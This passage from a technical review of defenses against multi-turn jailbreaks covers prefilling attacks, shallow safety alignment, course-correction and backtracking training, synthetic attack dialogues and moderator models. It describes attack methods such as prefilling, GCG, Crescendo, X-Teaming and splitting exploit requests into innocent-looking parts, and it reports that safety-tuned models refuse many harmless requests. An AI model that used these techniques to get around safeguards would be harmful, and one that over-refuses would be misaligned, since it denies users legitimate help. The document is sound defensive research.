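The gain was largest on long texts, though more than a third of the replies at 64,000 tokens were still unsafe at the highest effort setting. The low-effort figures may be unreliable because they conflict with the average of 27% safe replies that Fu and colleagues report for that setting across three lengths. The two figures in the table would give a higher average even if no replies at the third length were safe.

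The written reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b gives some idea of why more reasoning effort helps. At 16,000 tokens of context and low effort, the model failed to recognize the harm in 72.7% of cases. At high effort this fell to 13.0%, but the reasoning was about 12 times as long, which adds time and computing cost for users. In another 10% of cases at high effort, the model gave a warning but still complied.

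The second remedy was extra safety training for reasoning models, and it had a high cost. The team tested two existing methods on a 7-billion-weight model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Version | Safe on stated requests | Safe on implied requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With STAR-1 training | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |
| With SafePATH training | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |

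Both methods achieved a perfect score on stated requests, and SafePATH also helped a lot with implied ones. But both trained models refused more than a third of the harmless requests in XSTest, so some of the gain on implied requests may come from refusing much more of everything. The comparison doesn't include training directly on long or implied requests, which might improve safety with less over-refusal.

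In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published in September 2025, OpenAI also announced plans to route some sensitive conversations to reasoning models.

### What developers report about long conversations

The month before, OpenAI had written in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In the company's example, which doesn't involve a jailbreak attempt, ChatGPT might correctly direct a person to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

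OpenAI reported progress two months later in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It built a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to make models fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on longer conversations. OpenAI itself wrote the test, defined a good reply and reported the result.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes training aimed at risk that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to consider earlier messages when judging a later request, since a request that looks ordinary on its own may not be after signs of distress. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because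 a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

OpenAI also added "safety summaries," short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to another for a limited time. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them. The work covers self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

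Anthropic tests its models with simulated users who push toward a harmful goal over several turns. According to the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report published with the model, it responded harmlessly to all 300 harmful single-message requests about elections and behaved appropriately in 91% of 120 longer conversations on the same subject. Four other recent Claude models scored at least 99% on the single messages and between 88% and 93% on the conversations. The published rate combines conversations of different lengths, so it doesn't show whether failures became more common in later turns. The two tests also use different requests, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

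Refusal rates on single harmful requests can also fall without a similar decline in multi-turn tests. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, gives a harmless-response rate of 94.67% on single harmful requests, down from 97.09% for Mythos 5. Performance on multi-turn tests was generally in line with Mythos 5. In these tests, an earlier Claude model plays the user, following a description written by policy experts. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

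The same system card describes a case that better attention to context would not have solved. Outside testers spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce software exploits. In 10 of the 11 possible breaks they reported, they divided the work into requests that were individually defensive or educational. They never showed the model the target or the overall goal, so it could not infer a harmful aim from the context. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, each time with help from a less capable model.

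## Training models to stop after they have begun to comply

A model that misses the harm in a request may still notice it after starting to answer. Stopping at that point, called course correction, would block some attacks that get the model to start complying. Models learn little of this from ordinary safety training. Four groups tried to train models to do it in 2024, and all four reported that their models became harder to jailbreak. But their experiments only covered stopping within a single reply, and defending against a multi-turn attack usually requires the model to refuse in a later turn, after several helpful ones.

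### Refusals in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so a reply that opens cooperatively tends to continue that way. They named this problem shallow safety alignment.

They compared the safety-trained chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base versions. They took 330 harmful requests, collected harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, and gave both versions the same answers. At each position in the answer, they measured how much the two versions' predictions for the next token differed. Their measure was the KL divergence:

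KL = Σ p(token) · log [p(token) / q(token)]

Here p is the probability from the safety-trained model, q is the probability from the base model, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose the safety-trained model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and the base model 30% of the time. If we count only whether each model refuses, the KL divergence is about 1.1. If the models later give the next harmful word probabilities of 60% and 58%, and we count only whether that word appears, it is below 0.001.

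For both model families, the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. After those tokens, the safety-trained model predicted the rest of a harmful answer much as the base model did. Starting replies with a refusal also made the base models look safe. When Qi and colleagues made base Llama 2 begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot," its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

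The probability of a whole harmful reply is a product:

p(harmful reply) = p(first token) × p(rest | first token)

Safety training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by lowering only the probability that the model begins one. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.001 but, once it has begun, finishes it with probability 0.9. Fewer than one reply in a thousand would be harmful, but an attacker who supplied the first token would succeed nine times in ten.

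In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the start of the model's reply. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, and some APIs have allowed it too. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the attack succeeded 42.1% of the time with five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% with 40. Ma and colleagues argue that multi-turn attacks get the same effect through the conversation.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example replies for SFT do not write refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer, so the model never sees one. In RL, the model is rewarded only for replies it produces. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so RL has almost no chance to correct what follows one.

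Some models recover from a harmful opening far more often than others. Xu, Cai and colleagues (*Course-Correction*, 2024) gave ten open-weight models the first 10 to 80 tokens of harmful answers, placed after the real assistant tag so that they looked like the model's own words. For each opening, they sampled 20 continuations and counted how many turned away from the harmful answer within 32 tokens. Llama 3 8B Instruct did so 96.3% of the time and Llama 2 7B Chat 61.6%. Larger models were not always better, since Qwen2 7B scored 85.5% and Qwen2 72B only 18.2%.

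Despite its high score, Llama 3 rarely corrected itself under attack in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*. Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran 800 attack prompts on the model, and a refusal word appeared in the first five tokens of 478 replies and later than that in only 2. Both results can be right, because Xu and colleagues used plain harmful requests, while many of Yuan and colleagues' attacks disguise what they ask for. A model that recovers when the harm is obvious may still miss it in a disguised request.

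### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the safety training of Llama 2 7B Chat with 256 examples, each made of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model was trained to produce the refusal directly after the request, and otherwise after the request and the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, with *k* drawn at random from 1 to 100. In the latter case, the text switches to a refusal mid-sentence, which no human writer would naturally do.

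To keep the model useful, they added ordinary instructions paired with its own original replies. The combined loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was:

loss = 0.2 × [−log p(refusal | request, first *k* harmful tokens)] + 0.8 × [−log p(original reply | ordinary instruction)]

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
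| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix (HEx-PHI requests) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI requests) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training also raised the KL divergence at later positions, as intended. It reduced the model's ordinary usefulness only slightly. Judges preferred its replies to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

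These are large gains from 256 harmful examples. But the longest prefill tested was 40 tokens, well within the 1 to 100 used in training, so the results don't show what happens after several hundred harmful tokens. Nearly a fifth of the GCG attacks still worked, even though a cooperative opening should have become less useful to them, so something besides shallow alignment probably helps them succeed.

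### Which tokens carry the loss

Consider a request for a threatening letter, with a harmful answer that begins "Dear neighbor move out now." Treat each word as one token. A recovery example that cuts the answer after three tokens reads "Dear neighbor move I cannot write this." The table shows what the model learns to predict at each point, under this method and under the method of Yuan and colleagues, which trains a refusal at every position of the harmful answer:

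| Reply so far | Recovery example, cut after three tokens | Refusal at every position |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | No loss | "sorry" |
| Dear | No loss | "sorry" |
| Dear neighbor | No loss | "sorry" |
| Dear neighbor move | "I" | "sorry" |
| Dear neighbor move I | "cannot" | Not in the data |
| Dear neighbor move out | Not in the data | "sorry" |

Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 after "move," and "cannot" a probability of 0.6 after "I." The losses are then 3.9 and 0.5. Most of the loss comes from the token where the model starts to correct itself, because models can already continue a refusal once it has begun.

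The three harmful words in the recovery example are excluded from the loss, so the model reads them as context but isn't trained to write them. If they were included, the loss would contain −log p("Dear" | request), and reducing it would teach the model to start the letter. The model would learn to comply first and apologize afterward, and an attacker could keep the harmful part and ignore the apology. Ackerman and Panickssery dropped one version of their many-shot training over a similar worry, because it included the fake assistant's harmful answers in the loss.

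### Ranking early correction above late correction

Xu and colleagues used preference training. They started with 50,000 pairs of harmful requests and answers and cut each answer at four places, roughly a fifth of the text apart. After each cut they added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide" and had Llama 2 7B Chat write the rest. Human reviewers judged 98% of the results coherent.

Each request then had six replies, ranked from best to worst: a fully safe one, four corrections from earliest to latest, and the fully harmful answer. Six replies make 15 pairs, so the dataset has 750,000 pairs. The team trained on them with DPO, whose loss for one pair is:

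loss = −log σ(β · [Δ(better reply) − Δ(worse reply)])

Here Δ is how much the log-probability of a reply has risen since training began, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

This loss needs no mask. A harmful opening shared by both replies adds the same amount to both Δ terms and cancels out, so training acts only on the text after the replies diverge. Any other harmful text is in the worse reply, which training makes less likely.

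Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2 7B on these pairs. Both models got better at course correction and at resisting four known jailbreak methods, with no loss in general performance. Qwen2 7B already corrected course 85.5% of the time before this training, so it had little room to improve on the team's own test. Qwen2 72B, which rarely corrected itself, would have been the harder case.

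### A token that discards the reply so far

A model that corrects itself midway through a reply has still shown the user the harmful opening. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) adds a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the provider's software deletes the part of the reply before it and sends the user only what follows. The harmful text stays in the model's context while it writes the second reply, which may help make that reply safer.

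The SFT stage resembles recovery training, with the reset token placed before the safe reply and no loss on the harmful opening. The team cut each harmful answer at random places until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, flagged the opening as unsafe, so that the model would not learn to reset before it had written anything unsafe.

The DPO stage used two kinds of preference pairs. In the first, the preferred response was a harmful opening followed by a reset and a safe reply, and the rejected response was the full harmful reply. In the second, which was meant to discourage needless resets, the preferred response was a plain safe reply, and the rejected response reset partway through and turned harmful. About a tenth of the 13,627 pairs concerned safety. In early trials, an equal mix of safety and ordinary data made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

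Nearly all of the benefit came from DPO. On 1,033 harmful prompts, Llama 3 8B used the reset token 0.2% of the time after SFT alone and 49.9% after both stages. Its rate of unsafe replies was 1.5%, against 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without backtracking. (The paper's abstract gives 6.1% for that comparison model.) The gap was much wider under attack:

| Attack | Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training | Gemma 2 2B, backtracking | Llama 3 8B, ordinary training | Llama 3 8B, backtracking |
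|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| GCG suffix | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| AutoDAN (automatically rewritten jailbreak prompts) | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| Suffix search aimed at the reset token | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |

The last row gives results for a simulated attacker who knows the defense and has the model's weights. The attacker must find a prompt that makes the harmful reply likely while keeping the reset token unlikely at every position. With about four times the usual computing budget, this attack did about as well as plain GCG. AutoDAN did better than both without using any knowledge of the defense. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its long prompts, which read like hand-written jailbreaks, differed too much from anything in the training data. This suggests the defense may also do poorly against attacks that work through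 length.

Backtracking also helps against attackers who retry the same prompt. With ten samples per prompt, ordinary Llama gave at least one unsafe reply to 66% of the prompts, and the backtracking model did so for 16%. On harmful prompts, backtracking made users wait about a second longer for the first useful word.

This defense assumes that the attacker can't suppress the reset token. At the lowest token probability tested, the model gave twice as many unsafe replies. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer could lower the probability in the same way, or could keep the text that a reset deletes.

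### Refusing at any position

The method of Yuan and colleagues, which the 2024 human red-teaming study tested under the name DERTA, combines recovery examples with a second term in the loss:

loss = −log p(safe reply | request, first *k* harmful tokens) − Σₜ log p("sorry" | request, harmful tokens before position *t*)

A recovery example trains the model to stop complying at one point in a harmful answer, while the second term trains it to stop at every token. Neither term puts loss on the harmful tokens themselves. The training set had 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary ones.

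The team trained Llama 3 70B with each part separately and then together. The table shows attack success rates for a harmful request hidden in a code-completion task, for a prompt without role tags that the model simply continues, and for SelfCipher, which puts a few harmful examples in the prompt:

| Training | Code completion | No role tags | SelfCipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 86.0% | 95.0% | 51.5% |
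| Recovery examples only | 88.0% | 25.0% | 21.5% |
| "Sorry" at every position only | 28.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Both | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Recovery examples did not help against the code attack, where the harm becomes visible only as the model fills in the code. The second term accounts for most of the gain against this attack. Of the attacks tested in these experiments, SelfCipher is the most similar to a many-shot attack, but it uses far fewer examples.

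The average success rate across six attacks fell from 70.6% to 8.8%. The model also refused 64.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 18.8%. Adding 200 XSTest requests to the training data brought this down to 18.0% but raised average attack success to 13.2%. The team measured the improvement on the remaining XSTest requests, so it may not extend to other harmless requests that look dangerous.

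Yuan and colleagues also tried an attack that targeted the defense, prefilling a reply that apologizes and then offers the answer anyway. The model stayed safe on every request, but the attack used one fixed template, which is a much weaker test than a search that adapts to the model.

Human attackers in the 2024 red-teaming study broke the 8-billion-weight version of this model on 87.9% of behaviors, compared with 8.8% for that template. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since the study counted a behavior as broken if any one attacker succeeded, and part may come from the model's smaller size.

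### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Some later methods discard less of the reply. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains a model to return to any earlier point and replace only the bad part, on the grounds that discarding pages of text over one toxic sentence is wasteful. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) does this with two special tokens, one for the kind of violation and one for how far to go back.

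Other papers try directly to extend safety training deeper into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides preference training into stages and measures how strongly the trained model suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Average suppression between token positions 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) repairs models that lost their safety training through fine-tuning. After the repair, prefilling attacks still succeeded 44.5% of the time, which was lower than with the competing methods but in the range that Qi and colleagues measured on Llama 2 7B Chat before they added any recovery training.

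A few more tests have also used attackers who know or adapt to the defense. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to plan an answer, check its safety and only then reply. The team attacked it with a prefill they had written to imitate the start of the model's own safety check, and the share of safe replies still averaged over 90%. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tested models trained to reason about safety before answering. It used PAIR, an existing method in which an attacker model revises its requests, for eight rounds. The attacks succeeded 18% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B, down from 68% with ordinary instruction training, but on the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B the rate fell only from 88% to 68%.

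*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes genuinely deep alignment as an open challenge. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, who worked on the study by Qi and colleagues, called deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient.

### From one reply to the next turn

Recovery training raises the first of these probabilities, and a multi-turn defense needs the second to be high:

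- p(refusal | request, harmful tokens so far)
- p(refusal | earlier requests, complete earlier answers, new request)

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the model's earlier answers are finished, the user has written a new message, and the context is longer. A full answer can be hundreds of tokens long, but Qi and colleagues tested openings of at most 40 tokens and Xu and colleagues tested openings of at most 80. Yuan and colleagues expect their method to extend naturally to multi-turn dialogue, but they acknowledge that they trained on single turns and have not verified this.

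There is some reason to expect this training to help. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognizing harm are much clearer at the tokens that open an assistant turn than in the text of the reply. The team inserted those tokens partway through harmful replies, and the signs grew clearer as the harmful text got longer. Every new assistant turn begins with such tokens, so a model that has just given a harmful answer might refuse more easily at the next turn than in the middle of a sentence.

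In a Crescendo attack, the model's early answers are usually harmless, so there is nothing to recover from until the last turn. Recovery training could still help then, if the model began the harmful answer and stopped. But the red-teaming result for DERTA suggests that this often fails, since most of the successful attacks took several turns. The extra turns may not be why those attacks succeeded, though, because automated single-turn attacks also broke the DERTA model on most behaviors.

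Training directly on multi-turn conversations works, at least for attacks built from harmful examples. Ackerman and Panickssery's many-shot training has the same structure as a recovery example, with harmful answers as context and loss only on the final reply. But its harmful answers were always in earlier turns, so its success doesn't show whether training the model to recover within a single reply would have been enough.

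Nobody seems to have directly tested whether training a model to recover partway through a reply also helps it refuse after it has complied in earlier turns. A test could place one or more harmful answers in the conversation history and compare how often a recovery-trained model and a copy without that training refuse the next request. Running both models on Crescendo attacks would cover the case where the earlier answers are harmless. Ma and colleagues compared their own method, which has the model state a safety decision before it replies, with six other defenses on multi-turn attacks, but none of the six trains a model to recover partway through a reply. The test would also need harmless conversations that contain dark material, such as a crime novel in progress, because a model that learns to stop after harmful text could easily learn to abandon those too.

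## Fine-tuning on synthetic multi-turn attack dialogues

Ordinary safety data contains few conversations in which the model refuses after several friendly answers, and writing them by hand is slow. Several groups have therefore generated them with an automated attacker, replaced the target model's harmful reply with a refusal, and fine-tuned models on the resulting conversations.

Two public datasets, SafeMTData (2024) and XGuard-Train (2025), follow this approach. Training on either one cut the success rate of the attacker that generated it by about half or more. Against other attackers, the results ranged from a large improvement to none. The number of attempts each attacker makes seems to explain part of this variation.

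### From a successful attack to a training example

To build the training data, developers start with a list of harmful requests. For each one, an attacker model holds a conversation with a target model and steers it toward the request. A judge model scores every reply, typically from 1 for a full refusal to 5 for full compliance. When a reply's score crosses a set threshold, developers delete the reply, have a model write a safe one in its place and end the conversation there.

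SFT then makes the safe reply more probable given everything before it. If the harmful request comes at turn *k*, with q for the user's messages and r for the replies, the loss is:

loss = −log p(safe reply | q₁, r₁, …, qₖ₋₁, rₖ₋₁, qₖ)

Ackerman and Panickssery's many-shot examples have the same structure as these dialogues, but their earlier answers are harmful, which is a clear sign of an attack. Most of the earlier answers in these dialogues are harmless, so the model has to detect where the conversation is heading.

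Developers also mix in ordinary conversations. Without them, every long conversation in the training set would end in a refusal, and the model could learn to refuse at the fifth turn whatever the subject.

### Where the refusal goes

Suppose a user wants a fake bad review of a café he has never visited. He asks how much reviews affect a café's business, then what makes a review believable, then how review sites catch fakes. Next he asks for a sample angry review of an invented café. Finally, he asks the model to rewrite it about the real café.

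If the training example puts the refusal at the final request, the model learns to answer questions that a café owner might ask and to decline the harmful one. Putting the refusal earlier, at the question about how sites catch fakes, teaches the model to decline an innocent question. Nothing harmful has happened by that point, so the topic is the only cue it can learn from.

A refusal can also come too late. If the model refuses only when the user asks for ten more versions, the user already has the fake review. The harmful reply stays in the training example, so the developer has to leave it out of the loss, as in recovery training.

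The request for a sample review is a hard case, because writing the sample is most of the work of faking a review. In practice, the outcome in such cases depends on the judge's threshold. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced XGuard-Train, counts an attack as successful only when a reply scores 5, so replies scoring 3 or 4 stay in the conversation. Lowering the threshold would catch more borderline help, but also harmless answers. In one of the paper's sample dialogues, the judge gave a 3 to a reply about why children find it hard to report abuse, which a teacher could easily want to know.

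There is some evidence that the innocent-looking steps matter to the attack. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, took successful attacks, deleted one earlier exchange at a time and had the target model answer the final request again. The new reply was safe in 47.1% of cases. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since the target wrote a new reply each time. Still, a model that became cautious at the right earlier step could probably stop many attacks there.

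He and colleagues then used preference pairs to train Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with safer replies either at the final step only or at the risky earlier steps as well. *MUSE* (2025) also uses preference pairs and rewrites replies at risky intermediate turns. Adding the earlier rewrites made little difference to safety. On 159 harmful requests, three fewer attacks succeeded with one attacker, one fewer with another and one more with a third. Scores on two ability tests rose slightly, which could be due to chance. So far, there is little measured benefit from intervening before the harmful request.

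### SafeMTData

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, built SafeMTData with their own attack, ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful subject by asking about people and institutions connected with it. (The paper first appeared as *Derail Yourself*, and its later version calls the attack ActorBreaker.)

The dataset is based on 600 harmful instructions from the circuit-breaker training data, filtered to avoid overlap with HarmBench. An open-weight model, WizardLM-2, attacked DeepSeek's chat model, aiming for three successful conversations per instruction. DeepSeek's model then wrote a refusal for each conversation, placed where the judge first found a harmful reply. The dataset has 1,680 dialogues, although an appendix gives the number of successful attacks as 1,000.

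For every attack dialogue, the team added two examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct for three passes through the data with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. The table gives the success rate of their own attack, followed by scores on tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and conversation (MT-Bench, out of ten):

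| Attack dialogues in training | Attack success | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 77.9 | 66.5 | 58.5 | 6.6 |
| 500 | 34% | 75.5 | 66.8 | 55.5 | 6.1 |
| 1,680 | 32% | 73.3 | 66.9 | 52.4 | 6.0 |

The first 500 dialogues produced nearly all of the safety gain. The other 1,180 lowered attack success by two more points and reduced mathematics and programming performance by about as much as the first 500 had. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and leave a better solution to future work. SFT may be a weak way to use the data, since circuit breakers trained on the same dialogues reduced attack success to 16.5%.

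The model was fine-tuned on conversations that a different model had taken part in. This would be a problem if the course of an attack depended heavily on each model's replies, as Russinovich and colleagues warned about Crescendo. ActorAttack depends less on the target's replies. Its attacker can guess them and write the whole conversation in advance. These prepared conversations succeeded 72.7% of the time on average across five models, compared with 81.2% when the attacker adapted to the real replies. Dialogues made with one model can therefore be useful for training another, at least with this kind of attack.

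### XGuard-Train

X-Teaming, the attack used to generate XGuard-Train, starts with a planner that writes attack plans, each with a persona, a setting and a path from neutral topics to the harmful goal. An attacker then conducts the conversation, and a judge scores each reply. If the score falls, another component rewrites the attacker's last message and tries again.

Rahman and colleagues ran it on 10,000 harmful behaviors in 13 risk categories and collected 30,695 dialogues, about 18 times as many as in SafeMTData. Their average length is almost the same, at 5.1 turns. The researchers replaced each harmful final reply with a refusal that fits the conversation and explains why the last request is unsafe.

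The training mix has one ordinary example, from a collection called Tulu-Mix, for every two attack dialogues, the reverse of the ratio used for SafeMTData. *TRACE* (2026) kept this ratio when rebuilding the defense for its own tests, using 20,000 attack dialogues and 10,000 ordinary ones.

Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on a 14,000-dialogue subset. For comparison, they trained copies on Tulu-Mix alone and on Tulu-Mix with SafeMTData. The Tulu-Mix copies serve as the "before" figures, which usefully separates the effect of the attack dialogues from that of fine-tuning in general. Two of the X-Teaming cells below have two values, because the text and the table of the paper disagree:

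| Model and training data | X-Teaming success | ActorAttack success | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu-Mix only | 80.5% | 44.0% | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with SafeMTData | 49.1% or 93.7% | 8.9% | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with XGuard-Train | 22.6% or 52.2% | 18.9% | 59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Tulu-Mix only | 79.2% | 21.4% | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% | 63 |

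The higher values come from a heavier attack, with 50 plans per behavior, up to ten turns and more rewriting. The lower ones probably come from the standard setting of ten plans and seven turns. The 80.5% for the Tulu-Mix copy is not marked as a result of the heavier attack, so it is probably fairer to compare it with 22.6%. Still, the heavier attack succeeded against the best-defended Llama model on about half of the behaviors.

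Fine-tuning moderately reduced the models' abilities. MMLU scores did not change, but Qwen lost seven points on GSM8K, and both models lost four or five on HumanEval. Errors on XSTest, which also includes some harmful requests, rose from 24.0% to 28.0% on Llama and fell from 34.9% to 27.8% on Qwen. The copy of Qwen trained on SafeMTData fell from 70 to 33 on GSM8K, which looks like a fault in that run, because He et al. saw a drop of only 5.5 points when they trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the same dataset.

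Rahman and colleagues credit XGuard-Train's advantage over SafeMTData to scale and variety. Their comparison can't separate the two, because the XGuard-Train subset had about eight times as many attack dialogues. Variety seems the more likely explanation, since Ren and colleagues gained so little from increasing 500 dialogues to 1,680. X-Teaming's attack plans scored 0.702 on a measure of how much plans differ from one another, compared with 0.278 for ActorAttack's.

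A later dataset applies the recipe to models that take images. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) describes MINT-Safe, a set of 11,270 synthetic dialogues with several images each and 500 separate refusal examples. GPT-4o wrote many of the refusals, beginning them with "I'm sorry". This uniform opening makes refusals easy to learn but could also produce the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues described.

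### Whether the models learn the attacker's style

Automated attackers repeat certain patterns. For example, ActorAttack often uses questions about historical figures and organizations, and X-Teaming tends to open with a persona. A model trained on dialogues from one attacker could learn to recognize its patterns and remain vulnerable to other attacks. Results against attackers not used in training are mixed.

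For SafeMTData there are tests from two independent groups:

| Tuned model | Attacker | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Rahman and colleagues) | ActorAttack, used for the data | 79.0% | 21.4% |
| | Crescendo | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| | X-Teaming | 85.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (He and colleagues) | ActorAttack, used for the data | 47.2% | 3.1% |
| | MUSE-A | 51.6% | 9.4% |
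| | He and colleagues' own attacker, trained with RL | 87.8% | 28.3% |

(He and colleagues give 34.6% elsewhere for ActorAttack on the untuned Qwen model, which would still leave a large drop.)

Crescendo and MUSE-A lost most of their success against the trained models, so the training taught something more general than ActorAttack's patterns about how conversations drift toward harm. But SafeMTData gave Llama 3 8B no protection against X-Teaming.

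One reason may be that X-Teaming tries so many times. If each plan succeeds with probability p, and the plans are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* plans works is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten plans, halving p from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the overall success rate only from 99.4% to 89.3%. A defense can therefore make each attempt much less likely to work and still look ineffective against an attacker with ten attempts. Rahman and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Against the Llama model tuned on SafeMTData, ten plans without the rewriting component succeeded on 70.7% of behaviors, which by the formula corresponds to about 12% per plan, and 40 plans succeeded on 97.6%. When He and colleagues gave X-Teaming a single attempt of at most five turns, it succeeded on only 46.5% of HarmBench requests against an undefended Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

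The number of attempts doesn't explain everything. On both models Rahman and colleagues tested, each dataset protected better than the other against the attacker that produced it. On Qwen, XGuard-Train only lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 21.4% to 18.2%, while SafeMTData lowered it to 8.8%. Rahman and colleagues suspect that SafeMTData fits one attack method too closely, and the Qwen result suggests that their own dataset, XGuard-Train, has some of the same problem.

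Conversation length may be another gap. Against the Llama model tuned on SafeMTData, X-Teaming succeeded 19.5% of the time with a limit of two turns and 92.7% with a limit of eight. The training dialogues averaged about five turns. However, Rahman and colleagues ran this test only on the tuned model, and an untuned model would probably also become more vulnerable with more turns.

The tuning also sometimes made models less safe on single messages. In He and colleagues' test, training on SafeMTData raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 3.9% to 9.0% and that of disguised ones from 36.4% to 41.8%, although well-known jailbreak prompts of the "do anything now" type worked less often. Rahman and colleagues found that training on XGuard-Train raised the success rate of a collection of single-turn jailbreaks from 10% to 18% on Llama but lowered it from 8.75% to 5.5% on Qwen. The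 increases may be partly due to the opening question in these dialogues nearly always getting a helpful answer, which could teach a model that first messages are safe. Adding single-turn refusals to the training data would be an easy way to test this.

Neither Ren and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues report multi-turn tests with human attackers. The MHJ conversations would have been a natural test of whether the training carries over to them.

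### Training a separate moderator

Developers have to repeat fine-tuning for every model. Kuo and colleagues instead trained a small moderator, STREAM, that monitors the conversation between the user and any target model. When it detects a risk, it adds a warning to the user's latest message, and the target still generates the response.

The training data consists of 2,177 multi-turn attack dialogues against GPT-4-series models, drawn from ActorAttack, Chain of Attack and other known methods. Human raters labeled every turn for whether it showed an intent to attack and, if so, for its severity and which of 37 categories of harm it fell under. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning to support each label. Because every turn had a label, the developers didn't have to pick a single turn for a refusal. But the raters knew the attacker's goal from the start, which the moderator doesn't. For example,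 a question about how review sites catch fakes looks suspicious to a rater who already knows the attacker wants to post fake reviews.

The moderator started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. The table gives attack success and MMLU scores for the target model without and with STREAM:

| Target model | Crescendo | ActorAttack | X-Teaming | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% → 18% | 62% → 14% | 100% → 90% | 91.3 → 87.2 |
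| o4-mini | 88% → 48% | 66% → 30% | 100% → 86% | 92.1 → 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano 8B | 82% → 48% | 60% → 32% | 100% → 92% | 61.9 → 57.5 |

The improvement clearly came from the training, since the same small model used as a moderator without it left GPT-4.1 almost as vulnerable as before, with attack success rates of 82%, 58% and 98% on the three attacks. With the trained moderator, success rates fell sharply for Crescendo and ActorAttack but only slightly for X-Teaming, much as with SafeMTData. GPT-4.1 benefited much more from the warnings than the other two target models.

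All three targets lost three to four points on MMLU. False alarms on the benchmark's harmless questions are a likely cause. The moderator is instructed to raise an alert whenever it is in doubt, and a warning attached to a question about chemistry or law could make the target's answer worse.

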